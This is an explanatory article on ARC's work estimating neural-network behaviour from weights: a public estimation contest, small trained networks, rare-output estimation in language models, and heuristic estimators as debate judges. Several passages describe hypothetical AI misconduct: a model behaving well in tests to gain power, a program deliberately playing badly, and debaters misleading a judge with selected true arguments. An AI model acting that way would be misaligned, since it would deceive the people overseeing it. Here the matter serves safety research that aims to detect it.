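For both half-spaces and formulas, ARC's estimators match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm for formulas, based on simulated random walks, assumes less randomness in the formulas. It expands each factor into simple components whose signs must be random, but an adversary can choose their sizes. Hilton and colleagues later built on this work to develop an estimator that strictly beats sampling on random formulas.

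These estimators only have to be accurate on average over random formulas. So they don't solve the problem of counting the solutions of an arbitrary formula, and they aren't guaranteed to be accurate on a formula in which someone has hidden structure.

The permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the sum of n! products of its entries, is harder to estimate. If each entry is randomly 1 or −1, guessing that the average product is zero easily beats sampling. Any two products are uncorrelated, so the guess has an expected squared error of 1/n!. For n = 10, sampling would need more than three million runs to do as well. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1, products that share entries tend to be 1 together, so this argument no longer works. ARC's estimator does clearly worse than sampling on these matrices, which have a kind of symmetry that doesn't quite fit the theory behind the method for half-spaces.

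### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that runs programming contests, invited the public to improve on the algorithms for random MLPs. The organisers admit in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that their own methods break down as networks get deeper. They allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible algorithms not to use sampling.

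Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average value of every neuron for standard normal inputs. According to AIcrowd, only the last layer counts towards the ranking. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. Of two equally accurate programs, the one that uses less compute therefore scores better, until the multiplier reaches its minimum, which was 0.1 in the later rounds. The final ranking is based on running one chosen entry per team on new networks.

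| Round | Width | Layers | Budget in FLOPs | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

The Phase 1 figures come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). In every round, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. Most of the prize money depends on the score alone, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic idea. For those prizes, ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favor mechanistic methods over ones that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

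In the warm-up round, the best entries appear to have been variants of ARC's third-order cumulant method, combined with small trained networks that took the cumulants as input. In Phase 1, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

### Why sampling did better in Phase 1

The successful samplers chose their inputs carefully. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles every output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. Several teams used a Kerdock design, a fixed set of directions spread very evenly over a sphere in 256 dimensions. The complete version has 66,048 directions, consisting of 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions and their opposites. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes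 one such entry, which scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling. Like other quasi-Monte Carlo methods, sampling with a Kerdock design is still inductive in ARC's sense.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published methods, reports that the best was about seven times better than plain sampling. This entry, from Team Puffi, sampled with a Kerdock design and corrected the result using a cumulant-like analysis of the first nine layers. The correction reduced the error by about 18%. The survey also describes the team's attempt without sampling, which cut the error of ARC's third-order method by 77%, but the remaining error was still about eight times that of a Kerdock design.

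Methods that follow a distribution through 32 layers carry the error from each layer into the next. Another team tested how much such a method would improve if the true means and covariances replaced its estimates at every layer. Even with these values, which are unavailable in practice, the method would have placed about fifth. In a plain-language account, jamesrahenry reports that two teams independently improved such formulas about threefold by multiplying the answer by roughly 0.992. They found the number by trial and error, and nobody has been able to derive it. The unexplained correction suggests that the formulas miss something systematic in deep networks.

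The published methods may not include the best ones, since competing teams had a reason to keep theirs secret. The organisers removed two top entries from the public ranking, and no published technique could explain how accurate those entries were.

### Phase 2

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give cumulant methods a better chance, reducing the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error rule holds, this should make the errors of third-order methods about 500 times smaller. The participants' published figures roughly fit this prediction. A third-order method had a squared error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in Phase 1, and a similar method had a squared error of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ in Phase 2, about 270 times smaller.

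*Everything we tried* describes the entry with the second figure, by a solo participant, 504aldo. Plain covariance propagation had a squared error almost 90 times larger than this entry's. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the allowed computation, because every ReLU layer creates new third-order cumulants that the program has to carry through all later layers. 504aldo brought it within the limit by rearranging the algebra and storing the contributions from older layers in compressed form. On 10 September 2026, an improved version was tenth of 139 on the public ranking, with a score about 200 times better than the best sampling methods 504aldo had tried.

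For networks of this shape, working from the weights is far better than sampling. But 504aldo's entry isn't purely mechanistic. Halving the error required fourth-order information, which would have taken too much compute to calculate in full. 504aldo found that the part left out was roughly proportional to the covariances, and fitted the constant for each layer on eight public networks. Nobody has explained why the proportionality holds, so using it on a new network assumes that the network resembles those eight.

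The highest-ranked entries in September were more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 40% less computation, but their makers hadn't yet disclosed the methods. 504aldo had measured 25 methods that failed, which ruled out many ways the leading entries might work, and guessed that they represented the cumulants in an entirely different way. Submissions closed on 17 October. An AI model, Claude, wrote all of 504aldo's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. Most of the detailed reports from Phase 1 describe a similar division of labour.

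## Can explanations be found for trained neural networks?

So far, researchers have found full explanations only for very small trained networks. The largest one ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the largest language models have trillions. ARC hopes to handle larger networks by building the explanation during training, while the structure is still forming. AIcrowd, which ran ARC's contest on random networks, calls methods for trained networks "the ultimate goal, and remarkably hard".

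### What training changes

The estimators for random networks can drop most higher cumulants because these are small when the networks are wide. Hilton explains that particular higher cumulants can become much more important in a trained network.

Suppose training has produced a neuron whose input is xyz, the product of three independent standard normal numbers. This input has mean 0 and variance 1, so a program that tracks only means and covariances treats it as normally distributed and estimates the average after ReLU as 0.399. The true average is 0.254. Including higher cumulants makes the estimate worse. The second, fourth and sixth cumulants of xyz are 1, 24 and 3,000. The standard series correction for the fourth moves the estimate to 0, and adding the sixth moves it to about 5. Yet the true average can be calculated in one line by using the fact that the input is a product of three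 independent standard normal numbers.

An explanation would supply that kind of knowledge. Hilton suggests a string of advice that identifies which higher-order terms to track. A program would update the string slightly at each training step.

The advice could also be a new probability distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. An estimator that works on average over that distribution should then work on the trained network. Describing the weights this way also compresses them, because structure already in the distribution doesn't have to be spelled out. In a simple version described by Eric Neyman, the estimator needs no explanation for any program that can't be shortened. For a program that can be, the explanation is a shorter program that quickly rebuilds the original, and the estimator is run on the shorter one. Hilton doubts that this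 works quite as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, and the useful thing to compress would then be the scrambled output.

### Building the explanation during training

The matching sampling principle requires only that a good explanation exists. Neyman also gives a "train and explain" version, which requires that an algorithm can find one. The training algorithm takes a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data, and returns parameters θ. The conjecture is that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which takes the same seed and returns an explanation π whose length is at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The estimator must match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

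Because both algorithms start from the same seed, the explaining algorithm can follow every step of training. It must also work within the same kind of limits on time or memory as the training algorithm. If neither algorithm has limits, this becomes the original principle, with the worst possible parameters and the best possible explanation.

If finding π takes as long as finding θ, the total work doubles. Neyman calls this an "alignment tax of 100%" and considers it small compared with the benefit of avoiding catastrophe. The figure is derived from the conjecture, not measured. The conjecture also doesn't specify how to write the explaining algorithm. Neyman says it is unclear whether a process with just enough time to find a structured network would also have enough time to find the compression that describes it.

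### A network with ten parameters

*AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation of the network, and scores these estimates in two ways. The practical score compares the estimate's squared error with that of a sampler given the same computing time.

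The other score, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much still looks like coincidence after the explanation. If a step of the explanation checks something that had one chance in 2ᵏ of being true, it adds k bits. Any accuracy that the estimate fails to predict adds more. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the bits of optimisation used to choose its weights.

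The clearest case has two neurons and ten parameters. The network reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to give the position of the smaller one, which in a list of two is the second-largest. ARC's analysis led to a version, built by hand, that is always right:

1. After x₀, the neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). The first minus the second is x₀.
2. After x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), only one of which can be positive.
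3. If the first is positive, x₀ is smaller and the output is position 0. If the second is positive, the output is position 1.

The trained network's weights have the same signs as these but different sizes, so the network makes occasional mistakes. To find out how many, ARC studied the difference between the network's scores for the two positions. The possible inputs form a plane, which divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights.

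In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the correct answer switches, and a₀ and a₁ would have to be equal there for the network to be perfect. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048. The mistakes therefore fall in two slivers beside the line. These slivers contain about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would take tens of thousands of runs to do as well as these few calculations.

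The surprise comes to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four accounts for 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4, and the two near-equalities add 11 each. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation that training did, since training probably had to tune those coefficients until they nearly agreed.

This analysis goes through the wedges almost one by one, so it doesn't extend to larger networks. Because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps, the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, and the analysis would take longer than sampling.

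### From 32 parameters to 432

The 32-parameter network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of cases. Its estimates are about as accurate as sampling for the same computing time, and ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than the smaller one. The work did show how to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

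ARC next put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters and 16 neurons, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Two together track the largest number so far. One holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds the previous maximum, or zero if it doesn't, and the other adds this amount to its running total one step later. Three more neurons combine these values with the latest number, and two of them track the maximum of a list with one number left out. Such values are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

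ARC used this idea to hand-build a 22-neuron network that is right 99% of the time. But the idea accounts for only five of the trained network's 16 neurons. Most of the other eleven have many strong connections, and the small errors in each description build up from neuron to neuron. The researchers could explain a good deal about how the network works but still couldn't calculate its accuracy well. Estimating that accuracy by sampling 10,000 runs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged others to find a mechanistic method that does as well as sampling in the same computing time, on average over noisy copies of the network. It would consider success on most of the larger AlgZoo networks a major breakthrough.

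Several readers tried to explain the network. One described four of the neurons with simple formulas based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network encodes positions as points along a spiral, and that once we know which neurons are active at each step, the rest of the calculation is linear. Even a description that fits the behaviour almost perfectly can fall short of the standard ARC set in response, which was to estimate the network's accuracy by deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them by running the network.

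In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a participant in ARC's contest later claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The code is private, but the summary gives both the calculated and the sampled accuracy as 0.953019. This match is suspiciously good, because a sampled accuracy is reliable to six decimal places only after more than 100 billion runs. The calculation may only have sorted the mistakes in a sample into categories.

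In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, said that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks in the way it wants, and that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. This sounds like a stricter standard than *AlgZoo* applies to explanations of its smallest networks. The difference may be that people worked out those explanations by hand, while ARC wants a scalable algorithm that produces them.

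### Networks with one trained layer

In 2025 ARC also did theoretical work on trained networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and training adjusts only the second. Neyman divides the task into two problems. The first is to match sampling for any second-layer weights, given a suitable explanation. The second is to produce that explanation from a full record of training, in time proportional to the length of the record.

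Ordinary cumulant propagation isn't expected to work here, because for badly chosen second-layer weights the largest cumulants may be of high order, as in the xyz example. ARC instead looks at the network's output just before the final nonlinear function. A polynomial in the inputs can approximate this output well. ARC's explanation is a set of tables, one for each degree, that hold the polynomial's coefficients. For the function xyz, the tables would record only that the output is the product of x, y and z.

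The tables fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer is wide enough. With 100 inputs, the table for degree 3 alone has a million entries. The first layer has 100 weights for each hidden neuron, so a network with 10,000 hidden neurons also has about a million parameters. ARC also believes that a program could learn the tables in parallel with training.

Once the estimator has the tables, it must compute the cumulants of the output. Each cumulant is an infinite sum whose terms come from multiplying copies of the tables together in different patterns. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has enough time to add up the important terms by brute force. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC needs faster ways to calculate the terms and to recognise which ones are too small to matter. By the end of 2025, ARC had made what Neyman calls substantial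 partial progress on this.

Even a complete solution might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm would be complicated. The setting is also narrow, because if the first layer stays random, training can only change how the network combines features that were there from the start. In ordinary networks, training also changes the features themselves, and later layers build on them.

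### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC tried its ideas on trained language models before it turned to random networks. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and asked how often it would get the highest score on random inputs. They used eight kinds of input, such as hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and Spanish words, and drew the tokens independently.

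For each model and kind of input, the researchers chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They estimated these probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in that many runs, so the reference values for the rarest tokens are rough. Each method they tested had a budget of 65,536 runs, too few for most of the target tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

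The best method based on the model's internals, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the presumption of independence. It runs the model on n inputs and records the activations, the values inside the network, just before the model computes the logits. It then splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b. If they are also independent, any a could have occurred with any b, so n runs give n² combinations, or about 4.3 billion for 65,536 runs. Sorting the values of a lets the program count the successful combinations quickly, without testing each one.

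The main alternatives were two forms of importance sampling, which favour inputs that seem to raise the target token's score. The simpler form adjusts the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other changes the input one token at a time in a guided random walk and did better on the larger models, perhaps because they depend more on how tokens interact. Both forms beat quadratic logit decomposition, which clearly beat plain sampling.

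This was a limited test of explanations because quadratic logit decomposition relies on samples and analyzes only the end of the network. The method therefore isn't mechanistic in ARC's later sense. Wu and Hilton called it an early proof of concept.

They also gave two reasons to keep looking for alternatives to importance sampling. One is that importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which may be impossible in practice. If a model returned the SHA-256 hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a particular hash, although the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. The other is that lowering an importance sampling estimate means finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do. A method that doesn't search for bad inputs could give them a new way to make a failure less likely.

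ARC then went back to simpler networks. Hilton explained in 2025 that a trained model has a lot of structure, and a mechanistic algorithm has to find and use all of it.

### Better sampling since 2024

Later work has changed the picture of which method won. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test with the same models and inputs. They objected to a step in the original scoring. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, Wu and Hilton's penalty was

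p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is infinite when q is zero. To avoid this, they had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would have those in a real application.

Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that it overestimates because its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent. They also tested a new method, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The program starts with a large set of possible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. It then multiplies the fractions that passed each threshold. For example, if a tenth passed at each of nine steps, the estimated probability would be one in a billion.

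Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. When both errors counted about equally, the new method was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Quadratic logit decomposition beat the new method under this penalty because it tends to overestimate.

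The new method still samples activations from a fitted distribution that treats their coordinates as independent. If that distribution has the wrong tails, the estimate will be wrong too. Parulekar and Liu claim only to have made the independence assumption explicit and easier to replace.

Other researchers have applied better sampling to whole outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished outputs seem more likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shift sampling towards them. The method improved estimates on both small models and large modern ones. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would be the probability that the event eventually happens, given the text so far. Before the first token,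 that probability is the number researchers are trying to estimate, so in practice they have to use a cruder guide.

All of these methods rely on running the model or sampling its activations. Some use its internals to decide where to sample, but none derives the probability from the weights. For trained language models, the progress since 2024 has been in sampling methods.

### What should an explanation spend its effort on?

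A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 came to doubt that explanations could be found for large models. At the time, ARC imagined searching for explanations automatically alongside training, guided by a score for their quality and limited by a computing budget. The researcher argued that the score would have to determine what is worth explaining, and that ARC had no good idea how to do this.

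Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them. A search that rewards such connections could use all its compute on physics that the model never learned, or on countless oddities in the model's workings. It might never find the explanation that matters for safety, such as that the model behaves well in tests because it predicts that doing so will gain it power.

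A supporter of ARC's approach replied that ordinary training already solves the same problem. Nobody tells a network which facts to memorise and which to derive from a general rule. It learns this by reducing its loss, so a well-chosen score might do the same for explanations. The critic was unconvinced, because training keeps whatever improves performance, but an account of why a model is scheming needn't make its performance any easier to predict.

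ARC also considered using a catastrophe detector to direct the search. A search for why the detector so rarely reports a catastrophe should focus on the parts of the model that affect the detector's output. The critic agreed that this might help, but said that ARC had no plan for tracing the output back to those parts.

Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan had changed and no longer seemed to need such choices. ARC used to think of a single estimator G(X | π), which estimates a quantity X from an explanation π. It now thinks of a family of estimators G_m(X | π), where m is the computing budget. A network with a trillion parameters would have a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters, which would cover all the structure the network learned and serve for any typical question about it. A very specific question, which takes n bits to pick out, might need about n extra bits of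 advice.

Most details of a network's behaviour have no structure, and there are too many to list. The new plan leaves them out of π. Instead, the estimator works out more of them as m increases, as it does for random networks. So no one has to rank the details by importance, and the search for π has a clearer goal. π should describe everything that training put into the weights.

This answers the objection as the critic put it, at least for purely computational systems. The gravity example no longer applies, because a theory that the model never learned isn't part of its structure. Christiano says the problem remains only in choosing which facts about real-world data to learn.

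But the new plan has to explain all the learned structure, which Christiano admits makes the agenda look "a lot more ambitious". A search with priorities could have succeeded by explaining a small part of the model, provided it was the right part. A search for π might also miss rare dangers. The matching sampling principle scores an explanation by its average error over random contexts. A mechanism that acts in one context out of a trillion hardly affects that average, so an explanation could omit it and still score well. The extra advice for specific questions might fill the gap, since picking out one possibility in a trillion takes about 40 bits, but someone would have to know which question to ask. ARC can reply that a mechanism complex enough to plan a deception must take up many parameters, and a full account of the weights would include it. Only experiments can show whether a search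 would find it.

### Christiano's two bets

Christiano describes ARC's plan as resting on two bets. The first, a broad form of the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely true. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of patterns by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns in the form of trained networks, so perhaps it can find the explanations too. He puts the chance of this at "less than 50-50".

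Christiano uses a chess program to illustrate success. Someone with an explanation of the program could predict how often it beats a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. The explanation would probably be far too large for a person to read, and it would not contain the word "trying". But if the program sometimes decided not to play well, the estimated chance of winning would drop in exactly those games. He expects a chess program to be about as hard to explain as a language model, except that the rules of chess specify its inputs exactly.

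He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems that outperform people in every area make its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently, to do so for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't. The former ARC researcher had reported that the group usually put its chances at 10 to 20%, but he thought the true figure was much lower.

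Christiano considers a 10% chance worth pursuing because he sees a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will fail before that point. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

He also expects the second bet to be testable soon. ARC is prepared to abandon any method whose compute requirements grow faster with network size than those of training. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

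## Could an estimator judge a debate between two AI systems?

A heuristic estimator could judge debates on some questions, but it would be easy to mislead. A debater who submits only valid arguments can still make the estimate very inaccurate by choosing which ones to submit. An opponent limits this error when both sides have equally strong arguments and equal numbers of turns, but for some quantities even that isn't enough.

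### From a human judge to a program

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using debate to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

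In the theoretical part of the 2018 paper, the judge can be any program that runs in polynomial time instead of a human, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. With perfect play, the debate then gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A heuristic estimator could take the judge's place when the question is about a formal quantity X. One debater argues for a high value and the other for a low one. They take turns submitting arguments, and the final estimate decides, for instance by whether it lies above an agreed threshold. Christiano and colleagues wrote this down in an appendix to their 2022 paper as

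max over π₁, min over π₂, max over π₃, … of Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ),

perhaps with a limit on the length of each argument. They wanted to know whether competition would solve a problem with selected arguments, and concluded that in general it doesn't. Nobody appears to have published a fuller proposal for a heuristic estimator as judge, or a test of one. The games with signs below are therefore illustrations of how such a judge would behave, not published protocols.

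### Valid arguments that mislead

Christiano and colleagues use a simple example to show that even an ideal estimator's estimate sometimes becomes less accurate when it receives a valid argument. If we know only that three numbers A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, the estimate of A + B + C should be 0. If a debater then proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

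When nobody has chosen the arguments with the answer in mind, this happens by bad luck. But a debater who knows all three values can cause it deliberately, and selection can do more damage when there are more terms.

Let X be the sum of 10,000 unrelated signs, each 1 or −1. Any one sign can be found with a short calculation. The default estimate of X is 0, and if the signs behave like coin flips, its standard deviation is 100. Suppose that 5,000 signs are 1 and 5,000 are −1, so X is 0. Both debaters know this, but the judge knows only the signs they reveal and treats the rest as coin flips. One debater, the high side, wants the judge to believe that X is positive.

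| Plus signs revealed | Minus signs revealed | Estimate of X | Estimated chance that X is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | about 50% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 98.6% |

With no opponent, the high side moves the estimate ten standard deviations from the truth. An opponent who reveals 1,000 minus signs cancels this error, but one who can reveal only 800 leaves the estimate at 200, about two standard deviations off, and the judge then assigns 98.6% probability to a false claim. A modest difference in how many signs each side can reveal is therefore enough to decide the debate, even if both sides say only true things.

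### What equal budgets can and can't do

Equal budgets prevent the bias in this game, but they don't help the judge find the answer. Suppose instead that there are 5,150 plus signs and 4,850 minus signs, so X is 300, an unusually large total that we would like the debate to reveal. The estimate is 0 whether each side reveals 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 signs. It starts to rise only after the low side runs out of minus signs, when the debaters have already revealed 9,700 of the 10,000 signs.

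The judge also can't use a steady estimate as a signal to stop, because in this game the estimate stays close to 0 from the first exchange. Letting a debater choose when to stop is worse. If each turn allows 1,000 signs and the high side may end the debate after any of its own turns, it will always finish 1,000 ahead. Giving each side the same number of short turns, fixed beforehand, avoids this.

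Equal budgets can be unfair when one side has stronger arguments. Suppose the signs are replaced with 9,000 numbers that add up to 0, of which 3,000 are 2 and 6,000 are −1. If each side reveals 1,000 numbers that favor it, the estimate is 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000, which is more than seven standard deviations too high. The side arguing for a low total would need two turns for each of its opponent's to bring the estimate back to 0. A judge could allow for this if it knew how strong each side's arguments were likely to be, but in a real dispute that is part of what it has to determine.

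In other settings, an opponent does more than cancel the first side's selection. In one experiment by Irving and his co-authors, debaters argued about images of handwritten digits by revealing a few pixels to a simple classifier. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Each revealed pixel is a selected truth, like a sign in the game above. But the pixels of an image are related, so a well-chosen pixel is evidence about the whole digit, while each sign is evidence only about itself.

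The critic's first message may matter most. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in tests on code and logic problems, most of the benefit during judging came from that message, and removing the later rebuttals hardly changed the judge's accuracy. It also recommends finding out whether the judge checks the critique's claims or simply accepts them as testimony. A heuristic estimator would have an advantage here because it recalculates from the arguments it receives and doesn't rely on testimony.

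### Debates that never settle

In the sign game, the estimate does reach the truth once the debaters have revealed everything. Christiano and colleagues constructed a series of cases in which it never does. They begin with an infinite sum,

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where each f(x) is a random-looking sign and s is a number between 1/2 and 1. Take s = 2/3. Because the plus and minus terms largely cancel, the sum is almost certainly finite, and its standard deviation is about 1.9. But the plus terms by themselves add up to infinity. A debater who reveals all the plus signs among the first million terms brings the estimate to about 149, and can go on raising it for as long as anyone will listen. An opponent can lower it without limit in the same way.

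The next case is the debate itself. Each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, so the average is still 0. Both sides reveal their largest terms first. The high side's terms are worth twice as much at any given point in the sum, but they are half as common, so the high side has to go further out to find them. The larger size outweighs the rarity. With s = 2/3, each of the high side's arguments moves the estimate about 26% more than the reply does. After a million turns each, the estimate is around 60, although the standard deviation of the true sum is only 2.7. If the debate continues, the estimate goes to infinity.

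A proof that X lies within some range doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we use the sum of signs again, but count a total above 1 as 1 and a total below −1 as −1. One side can bring the known part of the sum above 100 by revealing about 150,000 plus signs. The remaining terms are likely to contribute only a few units, so the estimate rises to almost 1. The other side then reveals enough minus signs to bring the known part below −100, and the estimate falls to almost −1. There are always enough terms left to reverse it again. Christiano and his co-authors note that a variant of this example would make a debate swing back and forth forever, so the result would depend on when the debate ended.

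In all these cases, large amounts on both sides nearly cancel. The 2022 paper describes such quantities as "poorly behaved" and suggests that other quantities may not have this problem. If selected arguments could also mislead an estimator about ordinary quantities, no estimator could pass the acceptance test, which requires a good argument to hold up against an adversary's. Christiano and his co-authors say this would call ARC's entire project into question.

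The sign game is a reason for caution even about finite quantities. Revealing all 5,000 of the plus signs would move the estimate by fifty standard deviations, and for longer sums the worst error, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of terms. The estimate converges only once the debaters have calculated most of the sum, when it is no longer needed.

### Allowing for how the debaters chose

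A human judge who heard 1,000 one-sided facts would ask how the speaker had found them. In the sign game, a judge who knows that the high side searched all 10,000 signs should learn almost nothing from seeing 1,000 pluses. Almost any series of 10,000 coin flips contains at least 1,000 heads, so the estimate should stay at 0.

Now suppose the low side reveals 800 minus signs. If its budget was 800, the estimate should still be 0. But if its budget was 1,000 and it searched everywhere and found only 800, then the other 9,200 signs must all be plus, and X is 8,400. The heuristic estimator returns 200 in both cases because it receives the same 1,800 arguments.

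Christiano and colleagues make the same point in general terms. If someone chose an argument because it raised the estimate the most, we also learn that they found no stronger one. A heuristic estimator can't use this information, because it makes no assumptions about where its arguments came from. Christiano and colleagues still consider its output a reasonable belief when nobody has cherry-picked the arguments. In a debate, both sides cherry-pick by design, so a good judge would need both an estimator and a model of the debaters, including how hard each one searched and what it was trying to achieve.

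Another possible protection is a guarantee that the honest side can always afford an effective reply. The 2022 paper contains a tentative principle of this kind. For every true statement φ and every misleading argument π⁻, there should be a reply π⁺ such that

|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ.

The vertical bars stand for length in bits, and δ is a fixed constant. The logarithm measures the estimator's remaining surprise, in bits, on learning that φ is true. So the length of the reply plus the remaining surprise shouldn't be much more than the combined length of the statement and the misleading argument. Christiano and his co-authors find it plausible that a principle like this holds, but they don't think the allowance for π⁻ fully deals with cherry-picking.

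The sign game shows how weak the guarantee would be. Specifying which 1,000 of the 10,000 signs to reveal takes about 4,700 bits. After seeing them, the estimator gives the true statement "X is not positive" a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, a surprise of only 85 bits. The condition therefore holds without any reply, even though the estimator is almost certain that X is positive, which is false.

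### Arguing about parts instead of adding up arguments

The original debate proposal, by Irving and colleagues, has a better way to settle a sum, which they describe for the number of primes below x. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half the same way, and they continue until only a single number is left. The judge only has to add, subtract, and check whether that last number is prime.

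This also works for the 10,000 signs. After at most 14 halvings, a single sign remains, and the judge can calculate it. Selection is no longer a problem because Alice must commit to a value for every part of the sum, and an opponent chooses which part to examine.

But the debaters have to know all the signs. Neither could add up 2¹⁰⁰ signs, and heuristic estimators are meant for sums like that. Alice might then state a total that Bob can recognise as false without being able to tell which half contains the mistake.

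Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had come up in experiments with human debaters. In her mathematical example, a large number is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and claims that each interval contains none. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but to point to it, Bob would have to factor the number, which may be far beyond either debater's ability.

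### Prover-estimator debate

The nearest published protocol to a debate judged by an estimator is a response to this problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer ask Bob to find the mistake. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability for the claim under debate. Alice gets a small initial reward that depends on how well the two agree.
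2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
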